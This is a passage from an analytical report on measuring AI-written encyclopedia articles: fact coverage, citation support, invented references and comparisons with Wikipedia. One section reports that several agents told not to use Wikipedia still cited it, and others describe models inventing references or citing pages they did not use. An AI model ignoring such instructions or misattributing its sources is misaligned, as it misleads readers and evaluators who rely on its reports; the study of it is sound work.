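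This is a single article, chosen as an illustration, but the pattern is unsurprising, since many web pages explain what a parasitic ant is, while a gene count may appear in only one research paper. The agents also did better in the writing test on subjects with more page views (a correlation of 0.48), while the length of the Wikipedia article made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are easier because more information about them is readily available.

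Missing details matter less than missing basics to someone who wants to know what a parasitic ant is, but more to a student who already knows and wants the figures. Such details are also what a model working from memory is most likely to invent, so an agent that leaves out a gene count it couldn't find has arguably done the right thing.

### Omissions and errors get the same score

An article can fail to cover a fact by omitting it or getting it wrong, and the coverage formula gives zero for both. Suppose two agents write about the subject of a Good Article with 150 facts. The first gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and omits 100. The second gets 45 right and 50 wrong, and omits 55. Both have a coverage of 30%, but the second article is much worse for its readers.

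Li and colleagues deal with this by counting correct, contradicted and missing facts separately. They then calculate a second score by dividing the number of correct facts by the total number of correct and contradicted facts. The first agent would score 90% and the second 47%. Li and colleagues use this score to train models, but it would work equally well for comparing encyclopedia articles.

Wang and colleagues instead separate errors from omissions with two conflict rates. One is the share of an article's statements that contradict facts in the Good Article, and the other is the share that contradict the page they cite. The rates can differ a lot, because when an agent copies a mistake from a newspaper it cites, the statement contradicts the Good Article but not the cited page.

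Of all the systems, LangChain with GPT-4.1 had the lowest share of statements that contradicted their cited source (2.94%) but by far the highest share that contradicted Wikipedia (24.69%). Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have stuck to what it retrieved but retrieved incorrect information.

I doubt the figures show this. The GPT-4.1 version's reference accuracy was only 7.34%, so if both percentages refer to the same set of statements, the cited sources neither supported nor contradicted about 90% of them. Of the rest, the sources contradicted about 29%, compared with about 4% for the GPT-5 version. The GPT-4.1 version seems to have rarely contradicted its sources mostly because it rarely cited a source that it could contradict.

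Wang and colleagues also praise the GPT-5 version for "maintaining low conflict rates across both dimensions". The praise is fair for conflicts with its sources, where its rate of 3.14% was the third-lowest of nine. But 10.45% of its statements contradicted Wikipedia, which was the third-highest rate of eleven and low only compared with the GPT-4.1 version.

All these rates are much higher than in Saeed and Razniewski's study, where Wikipedia refuted 1.2% of the claims GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. It would be strange if agents that can search the web really contradicted Wikipedia six or more times as often. The studies covered different subjects, and Good Articles contain a lot of detail that an agent could contradict. The judges may also have counted contradictions differently, since Saeed and Razniewski's program automatically corrected some overly harsh verdicts. Conflict rates are therefore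 more useful for comparing systems within one study than for comparing studies.

### Agents that cited the forbidden page

Several agents were told not to use Wikipedia but still cited the article they were supposed to match. Wang and colleagues call this leakage. A third of Perplexity's statements cited that article, as did 23% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Before calculating coverage, Wang and colleagues removed every statement that cited the Wikipedia page. This could make the score too low, because the agent might have found some of those facts elsewhere if it hadn't used the page. The score could also still be too high, because an agent that has read the page knows which topics to look up and can repeat its facts while citing other sources. The filter can't detect an agent that read the page but never cited it, so a leakage rate of zero doesn't prove that an agent obeyed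 instructions to avoid the page.

Wang and colleagues point out that the agents with high leakage still scored poorly, so access to the page doesn't guarantee a good article. However, the three systems that cited the page most also had the highest coverage and the lowest rates of contradicting Wikipedia. They may simply be better at searching, but reading the Wikipedia page would produce the same pattern. Among systems with little sign of leakage, o3 had the highest coverage, at 25.12%. That may be a better estimate than 30.76% of what the agents could find for themselves.

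Telling an agent to avoid a page is less reliable than blocking the page. Shao and colleagues removed the original article from STORM's search results, but this is harder to do with commercial products because outsiders can't control their searches.

### Newer systems and a different test

The Wiki Live Challenge was meant to be updated, but its published results still seem to include no systems newer than December 2025. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) quoted the same figures in *DRBench Pro* in October 2026. They also tested 16 newer and older agents on another benchmark built from Wikipedia.

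DRBench Pro builds a hidden checklist from links between articles instead of the facts in a single article. For each of 48 starting subjects, a language model selects useful links and follows them up to three steps. One chain starts at "Roguelike", a genre of video game, and leads to the game *Rogue*, then to permadeath (a character who dies stays dead), and then to save scumming (restoring an old saved game to get around permadeath). Each link becomes a checklist item, such as a requirement that the report state that *Rogue* has permadeath. The agent sees only a general request, in this case for a history of the genre.

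A typical checklist has about 306 items, and a judge model marks each one as covered or not. The breadth score gives the first link in each chain much more weight than the later ones. When each chain has three links, as is usual, the ten items closest to the starting subject determine 60% of the breadth score, although they are only 3% of the checklist. The depth score is higher for reports that follow some of the chains a long way. Overall coverage is the square root of breadth times depth.

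Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage, at 57.04%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 50.98%. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, which was also tested in the Wiki Live Challenge, scored 49.45%, roughly double its score there. The rise from 31% to 57% between the two benchmarks is therefore mostly due to a difference in scoring. Opus 5's lead of about eight points over o3 is better evidence of progress.

Even the order of the systems depends on the test. Perplexity's agent had higher coverage than o3 in the Wiki Live Challenge but lower in DRBench Pro. Results that Huang and colleagues collected from other benchmarks also disagree. Perplexity leads by 28.26 to 23.44 in Super Research, while o3 leads by 39.98 to 33.05 in DeepResearch Bench II, which tests whether reports contain information from expert-written ones. On a September 2026 leaderboard for DeepResearch Bench II, with GPT-5.5 as the judge,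 o3 still leads by 38.05 to 29.16, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026).

DRBench Pro also shows that many omissions happen during writing, when the model already has the information. Huang and colleagues gave seven models a fixed copy of Wikipedia to search and compared the material each model retrieved with the report it wrote. The reports omitted or only partly covered 47% of the checklist items that the retrieved material fully covered. The best model kept 88% of the items one link from the starting subject, but only 46% of those three links away.

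More searching can help too. On 24 of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45% in the researchers' own framework, where it made about ten searches per report. It scored 57% in a version of LangChain's framework, where it made about 134 searches per report. That is close to Claude Opus 5's 59% on the same tasks. But the reports were also about five times as long, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the searching and how much from the extra length.

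### Whether another good article would score higher

The most serious objection to coverage scores is that two good articles on the same subject can contain different facts. Two careful editors writing independently about parasitic ants would both explain what the ants are, but they might choose different example species and cite different experiments. Wang and colleagues don't report how much of a Good Article a second human-written article would cover. Without that figure, it's hard to say whether 30% is a poor result or not far below what a competent person would get. Researchers could estimate the figure by scoring Britannica's articles against Good Articles on the same subjects.

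A small experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much the choice of facts can affect coverage scores. Claude Opus 4.8 had selected the links and written the checklists for DRBench Pro, which might have favoured Claude Opus 5, so the researchers rebuilt the test with another company's model, Kimi K2.6. On ten sample tasks, Opus 5's score fell from 56.84% to 40.20%, and the scores of three other systems fell by 12 to 18 points. The four systems kept the same ranking, although Opus 5's lead shrank. Coverage scores may therefore be more reliable for ranking systems than for estimating what percentage of "the facts" an article contains.

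*GEIS* (2026), which describes a system for improving AI-written articles, compares them with 20 of Wikipedia's featured articles, but uses these as "high-quality reference documents rather than authoritative answers". This is fairer to an article that makes different choices about what to include, but doesn't give a simple measure of what is missing.

Length also complicates the measurement, since a short article can't contain every fact in a long one. When Huang and colleagues asked seven models to aim for 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by almost half on average, and their coverage fell from 49% to 43%. But longer reports don't always cover more. In the main test, Grok 4.5 covered more in about 1,700 words than Perplexity's agent did in about 9,000.

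A plain coverage score also treats all facts as equally important, so an article loses as much for omitting a gene count as for omitting what a parasitic ant is. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the subject. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them to get the fact's importance. Then:

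> weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts

Suppose a list has four facts about a chemist, two with an importance of 2 and two with an importance of 0.25. Plain recall is 50% for an article with only the two major facts and for one with only the two minor facts, but weighted recall is 89% for the first and 11% for the second.

The six models tested, all old by current standards, were better at covering a few of the most important facts than the full set. This fits the pattern in the article on parasitic ants. The broader claim that models do much better on precision than on recall has weaker support, because half of the models had higher recall than precision on one of the three sets of questions.

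Giving more weight to the main points also brings scores closer to human judgments. Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports and compared the ratings with different ways of scoring the same checklists. The plain share of covered items had a correlation of 0.60 with the experts' ratings of overall quality, while the weighted score had a correlation of 0.83. However, a weighted score can stay high when an article omits most of its specialised detail, which the agents in the Wiki Live Challenge were worst at finding.

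## Testing whether citations support the text

Researchers who measure factual precision and coverage choose the sources they compare an article with, but readers usually have only the sources it cites. A citation may name a work that doesn't exist, give the wrong details for a real one, have a dead link, or lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim. Even a citation with none of these faults may point to a source the model didn't use.

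### Works that don't exist

Researchers check whether a cited work exists by looking up its title in bibliographic databases. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, did this for 69,557 references from ten models that had no access to search. Naser told the models to list at least eight papers on a topic, such as seismic design or drug repurposing, and to cite only papers they were confident existed. The share of references that Naser counted as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, which wrote most of LLMpedia, to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). Naser did not test the most advanced systems, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, which may do better.

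These rates depend heavily on how close a match has to be. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 against database records, with 60% of the score for the title and 20% each for the authors and the year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. But a model with web search looked up 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real papers. If scores of 65 or more count as matches, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Only 6% of the references below 80, or about 2.5% of the whole set, resembled no indexed paper. Most of the others were garbled versions of real papers.

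The study's headline range probably also understates the hallucination rate for references written purely from memory, at least with strict matching. Naser reports that 74.1% of references were hallucinated when the prompt asked for recent papers, and 55.0% when it asked for foundational ones. Both are well above the overall rate of 42%, which would be impossible if all three figures covered the same references. The overall rate seems to include a separate task in which the models only had to pick papers from a list they were given.

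In a control test, the prompts told the models not to cite papers, and none of the 3,030 answers contained any references. Naser also concludes from this that models invent references only because users ask for them, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

Far fewer invented references appear in papers that people submit. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from three preprint sites and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some real references never match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the share of unmatched titles before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the increase since then. By August 2025, the increase had reached 0.2% to 1.9% of references, depending on the site. At that rate, the four collections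 would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025. These percentages aren't error rates for any model, because people found many of the references without AI, and nobody knows which tools the papers' authors used or whether those tools could search.

Models that can search still invent some sources. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) asked three systems from mid-2025, all with web search, for literature on eight research projects. Of the 641 references that human experts hadn't also chosen, 22 (3%) were to papers that didn't exist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 21 of the 22. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, ten models and agents with search invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited.

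| Study | Could the model search? | What counts as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser, strict matching | No | References without a close match in three databases | 11.4–56.8% |
| Naser, looser matching | No | References without even a probable match | 9.3–23.8% |
| Hell and colleagues | Yes | Papers that don't exist | 3% |
| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* | Yes | Dead web addresses with no archived copy | 3–13% |
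| Zhao and colleagues | Unknown | Increase in untraceable titles in papers that people submitted | 0.2–1.9% |

The gap between 56.8% and 3% is due partly to how the studies count errors, not just to search. A real paper with a badly garbled title can count as hallucinated in Naser's study, but Hell and colleagues would count it as a real paper with a wrong detail.

### Wrong details and dead links

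Wrong details were much more common than invented papers in Hell and colleagues' test. Of the 641 references, 408 (64%) were to real papers but had at least one error in the title, first author, year, journal, DOI or link. Errors in the first author were the most common. ChatGPT Deep Research did best, with 78% of its references entirely correct and none invented.

In July 2026, Hell and colleagues repeated one of the eight projects with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 of the references they checked were correct. This is a big improvement, although a system with a 7% error rate would still get all 40 right about 5% of the time. The researchers think the improvement probably comes more from better use of search and checking tools than from the language model alone.

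A citation with correct details can still lead to a dead link. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, between 5% and 18% of each system's web addresses didn't open. The researchers looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. If it had a copy, they concluded that the page had since disappeared, and otherwise they counted the address as invented. This method can count a real page as invented, because the archive is incomplete.

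Separating dead links that once worked from invented ones helps to locate the fault. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent led to pages that had once existed, so the agent seems to have found them through an outdated search index. For four OpenAI models with ordinary search, every dead link appeared to be invented, which suggests that these models wrote some addresses without retrieving them. In a larger test with three models, the share of dead links also varied by subject, from 5.4% for business to 11.4% for theology.

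Dead links can also distort later tests, because a checker who can't open a page may leave that citation out. Suppose an article has 100 citations. Ten have dead links, and 72 of the other 90 support their claims. The checker would report that 80% of the citations support their claims, but a reader who tried all 100 would find support for only 72%.

### Citation recall and citation precision

The next step is to compare the source with the sentence that cites it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, whose two measures of citation quality are now standard. A language model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another checks whether the cited passages support the sentence.

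> citation recall of a sentence = 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, read together, support all of it; otherwise 0
>
> citation precision of a citation = 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant"; otherwise 0

A citation is irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

- its passage doesn't support the sentence on its own
- the sentence's other citations still support it when this one is removed

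The recall of an article is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose an article states that Ilse Varnholt, the made-up observatory director, took up her post in 1931, and cites a staff register and a guidebook. The register records her appointment and the year. The guidebook describes the telescopes and doesn't mention her.

1. Read together, the two sources support the sentence, so its recall is 1.
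2. The register supports the sentence on its own, so its precision is 1.
3. The guidebook doesn't support the sentence, and the register still does without it. The guidebook is therefore irrelevant, and its precision is 0.

The sentence has a citation recall of 100% and a citation precision of 50%. A reader can verify it but may waste time checking the guidebook first.

If the sentence added that Varnholt bought a new telescope in 1935, and the guidebook confirmed this, both citations would be necessary and would score 1. But if the guidebook dated the purchase to 1936, the whole sentence would have a recall of 0 and both citations would score 0, even though the register supports the claim about the appointment. ALCE also treats a citation as irrelevant if it supports only part of a sentence that another source fully supports. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their human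 judges gave credit for partial support.

The model's citations supported its text far more often when it received the sources before writing. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the 2023 version of ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% when given five Wikipedia passages for each question. When it answered from memory and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, recall fell to 26.7%, although the answers contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3%, compared with 40.4%). Many of the sentences written from memory were correct, but no retrieved passage resembled them closely enough to serve as a source.

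Human judges agreed with the automatic verdict on recall about 85% of the time. The automatic score becomes less reliable when a system uses it to choose its own output. When ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the researchers kept the one with the best automatic recall, automatic recall rose by 8.6 percentage points, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6. A system can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying a passage and citing it, so ALCE measures accuracy and fluency separately.

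### The 2023 audit of search engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) published the first well-known measurements of this kind on commercial products in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 queries to four search engines that wrote answers with citations. They hired 34 people to read the answers and the cited pages. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

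| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat's citations supported about one sentence in nine, but people rated its answers the most useful. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness rating. Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that this is because it often copied from its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied accurate statements about biological evolution instead. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the ratings show that people can find an answer helpful without noticing that its citations don't support it.

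*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) found a similar trade-off when comparing systems that quoted their sources with systems that reworded them. As systems reworded more freely, people found their answers more useful, but fewer sentences had proper citations and people took up to three times as long to check them. This is awkward for an encyclopedia, which has to summarise its sources in new words.

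Today's systems are much better than those of 2023, but support is still the weak point. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested citations in research reports by 14 models. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages often failed to support the text, and these failures became more common as the models searched more. A reader who checks only that the linked page is on the right subject would miss most of these errors. The Wiki Live Challenge found the same weakness in encyclopedia articles, where reference accuracy never exceeded 68%.

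### Citations the model didn't use

A model can write a claim from memory, look through its search results for a page that agrees, and cite that page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues would call this citation correct but not faithful (*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, 2024). A citation is correct if its source supports the claim. It is faithful only if the source was also among the documents the model retrieved and influenced what the model wrote.

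A model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" and cite a page that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have already known it and found the page afterwards. The text is the same in both cases, so a checker who sees only the finished article can't tell which happened.

To look for citations added after the fact, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model from the company Cohere designed to answer questions from retrieved documents. They used Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and gave the model five short Wikipedia passages for each one. The experiment had three steps:

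1. The model answered a question with citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor Penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its passages, and the researchers checked whether it now cited that document for the phrase.

The phrase alone isn't evidence for anything, so the researchers took a citation of the altered document as a sign that the model was only matching words. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 55% when the model had originally cited it for something else, and 57% when it was relevant but originally uncited.

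The paper's abstract describes this result as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is the share of trials in which a planted phrase attracted a citation, for the type of document where this happened most often. It isn't the share of ordinary citations that the model added after the fact. The percentages also appear to exclude the roughly one third of trials in which the original phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

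The experiment covers one model from 2024 and one set of questions. Wallat and colleagues also point out that it assumes the added phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the test with a control that the original lacked. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), van Dort and Heuss report some supporting evidence from inside another model, a small one with 8 billion parameters. They found that it chose citations by shallow cues, in a process that ran alongside the one that produced the answer.

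A more direct test is to take the cited source away and see whether the model still makes the claim. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses this as a score:

> reliance on a source = probability of the claim with the source − probability of the claim without it

If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.90 with the source and 0.30 without it, the score is the difference, 0.60, and the model relied heavily on the source. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is 0.02. The model may have learned the fact in training, but it may also have drawn it from another retrieved document, so a low score doesn't prove that the model relied on its training. Outsiders usually can't run this test on a commercial product, because they don't control which documents the model receives.

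A correct citation is enough for a reader who wants to verify a date. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires only that the source directly support the text, and a human editor who already knows a fact may also look for a source afterwards. Unfaithful citing, in which a model cites a page it didn't use to produce the claim, is more of a problem when no retrieved page supports the claim, because a model that matches words may cite any page that mentions the right name. In Wallat and colleagues' example, the model cites a page about Berlin's nightlife for the statement that Berlin is Germany's capital.

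### What automatic correction can repair

A program can often correct a reference's details by comparing them with a database record. *citecheck* (2026) describes a tool that extracts the references from a manuscript, looks them up in PubMed, Crossref and other databases, and returns a corrected list. *CiteAnchor* (2026) deals with more badly damaged references. It tests whether the remaining details identify exactly one real work, and can leave the reference unmatched if they don't.

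Dead links are also fairly easy to remove. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* introduces urlhealth, a small program that a model can use to test its own links before giving a final answer. With urlhealth, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

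The true figures are probably a little higher. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 11% were dead.

Checks on whether a cited work exists are not always reliable. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on documents with invented references. The tools often gave useful warnings, but they sometimes misread references, lacked records of real works, or gave inconsistent results. The databases are also becoming less trustworthy. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of untraceable works because other papers have cited them, so a simple search may appear to confirm an invented reference.

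Asking again is a low-effort alternative, because real titles tend to recur from one attempt to the next, while invented ones vary. In Naser's study, only 16.5% of the titles that a single model gave matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models gave. These figures may exaggerate the difference, though, because papers from the supplied lists would also have recurred across models.

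None of these methods checks whether the source contains the claim. *CiteAnchor* uses only the reference, not the sentence that cites it, and the urlhealth test measured only whether links opened. Zhao and colleagues think real sources cited for claims they don't contain are more common than invented sources and harder to detect.

Correcting a reference can make an unsupported claim harder to notice. Suppose an article cites an invented obituary of Ilse Varnholt, and a program replaces it with the closest real match, her aunt's obituary in the same newspaper. The title, date and link are now correct, but the obituary is about the wrong woman. Before the correction, a reader who searched for the cited obituary would have found nothing and might have become suspicious.

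Repairing this kind of error requires a program that reads both the source and the sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that one such tool, SemanticCite, judges support correctly 84% of the time when it can open the source. Another, CiteFix, compares the text with the documents the model retrieved and changes citations to point to the right ones. This works if the model cited the wrong document, but if none of the documents contains the claim, the writer has to find a new source, or change or delete the sentence.

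## Citation support in human-written and AI-written articles

In the Wiki Live Challenge, the best agent's cited pages supported 67.6% of its statements. That score is hard to judge without a comparable figure for human-written articles, and researchers have rarely checked human text as strictly as AI text.

### How often Wikipedia's citations fail

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) checked Wikipedia's biographies of 1,485 people, including everyone in the FActScore study. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to split the articles' introductions into about 49,000 claims and the main text into about 99,000. For each claim, the model selected up to three sentences of evidence and scored the support from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported). Claims that scored zero or less counted as unsupported.

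Wikipedia's style guide lets editors leave citations out of an introduction, because the introduction should only summarise the rest of the article. Walden and colleagues therefore compared claims in the introduction with the main text, and claims in the main text with the sources cited for them. The main text did not support 19.3% of the introductions' claims, and the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the main text's claims. The researchers have since revised these figures to about 22% and 30%.

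Most scores were close to either 1 or 0, so unsupported claims were usually missing from the source rather than contradicted by it. Many introductions gave a birth date or birthplace that appeared nowhere else in the article. Other claims, such as how somebody got a nickname, are hard to trace to any source.

The 26.5% covers only sentences that cite a source a program could download and read. Walden and colleagues left out printed books and paywalled articles, which most readers can't easily check either. Such sources may still explain some of the failures, because when a sentence cites both a web page and a book, the missing detail may be in the book. Editors also often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, and a check of each sentence against its own citation misses this.

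Other choices make the figure look better than it should. Partly supported claims don't count as unsupported, because their scores are above zero. The count also excludes sentences with no citation, and Walden and colleagues suspect that support would be lower if every sentence that ought to have one were included.

They also tried to trace claims in the introduction back to a source, and couldn't for 82% of them. Suppose an introduction describes Ilse Varnholt, the made-up astronomer, as director of the Karlsund Observatory. The main text repeats this, but that sentence has no citation that a program can follow. A reader who wants to verify Varnholt's job has no link to follow. This is inconvenient, but the 82% is not an error rate, since the source may be a printed book or may be cited one sentence later.

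Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge adds some uncertainty. Three of the researchers labelled 160 claims by hand, with two people judging each claim. Their agreement was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring about the model, but the low human agreement suggests that the claims are hard to judge consistently. It seems safest to read the result as "roughly a quarter" and to apply it only to biographies, which the researchers chose because they contain many plain, uncontroversial facts.

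### WikiCrow's gene articles

In *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) put human-written and AI-written text through the same test, and the AI text did better. The AI text came from WikiCrow, a system that writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. They built it at FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on automating scientific research.

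WikiCrow writes separate sections on a gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance. For each one, an agent does the following:

1. It searches for scientific papers and splits them into passages.
2. A language model summarises the most promising passages and scores each one for relevance.
3. If the evidence is thin, the agent searches again or follows the citations to and from the most relevant papers.
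4. A language model writes the section from the best summaries, with citations. Its instructions are to reply "I cannot answer" if the summaries don't contain enough information.

GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from that period, then adds an overview. An article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

The researchers generated articles on 240 genes that already had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub. They shuffled statements from both sets, removed the formatting and replaced the references with random numbers so that graders couldn't easily tell where a statement came from. Four hired experts, described in FutureHouse's *PaperQA2* as biology researchers at PhD and postdoctoral level, then decided whether each statement had a citation and whether the cited literature supported it.

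They graded 375 statements. The table leaves out 35 that didn't count as valid, for instance because the grader couldn't obtain the source. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Valid statements | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Unsupported, as a share of cited statements | 13.9% | 28.8% |

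The gap in cited but unsupported statements is 11.4 percentage points. With samples of this size, the true gap could be from about 3 to 20 points, so WikiCrow's lead is probably real. The graders also disagreed on nine of the 40 statements that more than one of them judged.

Skarlinski and colleagues then went through the unsupported statements themselves and sorted them by type of error.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
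|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 12 | 26 |
| Attribution errors | 10 | 16 |
| Trivial statements | 1 | 0 |

An attribution error means that another source in the article probably supports the statement, or that the citation is too broad, such as a link to a database's front page. Chance could easily explain the difference in attribution errors, but it is a less likely explanation for the difference in reasoning errors. Skarlinski and colleagues concluded that their system was less prone to "reasoning errors (or hallucinations)" than Wikipedia's editors.

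The data don't fully support this conclusion. The paper's "reasoning" category includes statements that contradict the source or stretch it too far, but also any statement that none of the article's cited sources supports. If a biologist added a true fact from her own knowledge and cited a loosely related paper, her statement would fall into this category even though her reasoning was fine. The paper doesn't report how many of Wikipedia's 26 cases were like this.

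*WikiCrow* (Cox, Hammerling and colleagues, 2023) describes a first version of the WikiCrow system, which got about 9% of 100 sampled statements wrong. These statements mostly failed because the system had misreported the source, whereas human-written statements mostly failed because their citations were missing or inappropriate. The system confused genes with similar names, such as GSDMD and GSDME, and misread phrases like "knockdown of a repressive gene", in which two negatives cancel out.

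The 2024 version of WikiCrow made the model note which gene each passage was about, and the graders found only two statements with mixed-up names. The overall error rate still rose from 9% to 13.5%, probably because the second test was stricter. The first test covered only single sentences with one source, and its graders could often recognise WikiCrow's text by its many references.

### What WikiCrow's lead depends on

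Genes are a good subject for this kind of system because the articles all need the same few sections, most of the facts are in scientific papers, and there is little political controversy. Wikipedia's existing coverage of genes was also weak. Cox and colleagues counted 19,255 protein-coding human genes, only 3,639 of which had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub. In *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer (2024) adds that the volunteer group for gene articles had become inactive. WikiCrow therefore did better than a neglected part of Wikipedia, and might not have done better than Good Articles.

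Access to papers also matters. FutureHouse's researchers could use full texts available through their universities, while many chatbots and most readers see only the abstract of a paywalled paper. Skarlinski and colleagues expected a model like GPT-4 to "hallucinate at high rates" if asked to write Wikipedia articles without such a system.

The method of dividing the text into statements may also have helped WikiCrow. A statement could contain several sentences, and one bad sentence made the whole statement fail, so longer statements had more chances to fail. The program cut WikiCrow's text at each set of references, but it took Wikipedia's statements from the sections of the web page. The paper doesn't give the average length of either. Cutting at the references also makes uncited statements rare, because sentences without a citation are joined to the next sentence that has one. This may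 account for some of the difference between 3.5% and 13.6%.

Bayer points out that the grading was looser than Wikipedia's own rules, because graders could accept a sentence that the source didn't contain if a biology undergraduate would know it. This applied to both sets of articles, so it doesn't necessarily change which set scored better. It would favour WikiCrow if its articles contain more general background. WikiCrow's sample article on the gene FAM83H suggests they might, since it explains, for example, that a process in skin cells is essential for forming the skin's protective outer layer.

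The test also didn't check whether the cited findings were correct or whether the articles covered their subjects fully. Graders judged statements only against the cited papers, so an accurate report of a discredited finding would pass. WikiCrow's articles were longer, at 1,219 words on average compared with Wikipedia's 890, but a long, well-cited article can still omit the disease a gene is best known for.

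Nobody seems to have repeated the blind comparison with current models or on another subject. The Wiki Live Challenge used newer agents on a wider range of subjects, but Wang and colleagues apparently didn't score the Good Articles' own citations in the same way. The best agent's failure rate of about 32% is slightly higher than the 26.5% that Walden and colleagues found for Wikipedia's biographies, but the judges and subjects were different, so the two figures don't reliably show which is better.

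Newer models have at least become good at finding errors in human-written text. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT 5 every day for a month to find an error in the featured article on Wikipedia's front page. It found at least one error that Bayer considered valid in 28 of the 31 articles. Bayer was the only judge and did not test AI-written articles for comparison, but the result suggests that even Wikipedia's best articles contain errors.

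### Student articles flagged as AI-written

*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review published in January 2026 by the nonprofit Wiki Education, gives a much worse picture of AI text. Wiki Education runs programmes in which university students and other newcomers write for Wikipedia, and it brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. For the review, its staff looked for AI-written articles among participants' work.

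They ran 3,078 new articles created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 (about 6%). None predated the launch of ChatGPT, and the flagged share rose each term afterward. About half of the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 checking the flagged articles by hand.

Only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, contained invented sources, which was fewer than expected. More than two thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant-looking sources for information those sources didn't contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

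The 7% is surprisingly low. If a model invents 10% of its references, which is near the bottom of the range Naser found for models without search, about 65% of articles with ten references will contain at least one invented source. Even at 2.5%, the share of Naser's references that resembled no known paper, 22% would. So the references in the student articles probably didn't come straight from a model's memory. The chatbots may have searched the web, or the students may have found the sources themselves. Wiki Education asks participants to put together a bibliography before they write, so a student could easily have combined real sources with chatbot text that wasn't based on them.

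### The missing control group

Wiki Education's staff didn't report checking any of the 2,900 unflagged articles in the same way, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure rate comes from AI and how much from beginners, who often cite badly. The staff also knew that Pangram had flagged the articles they were reading, which may have made them stricter. But they had expected fake sources and mostly didn't find them, so their expectations didn't determine the result.

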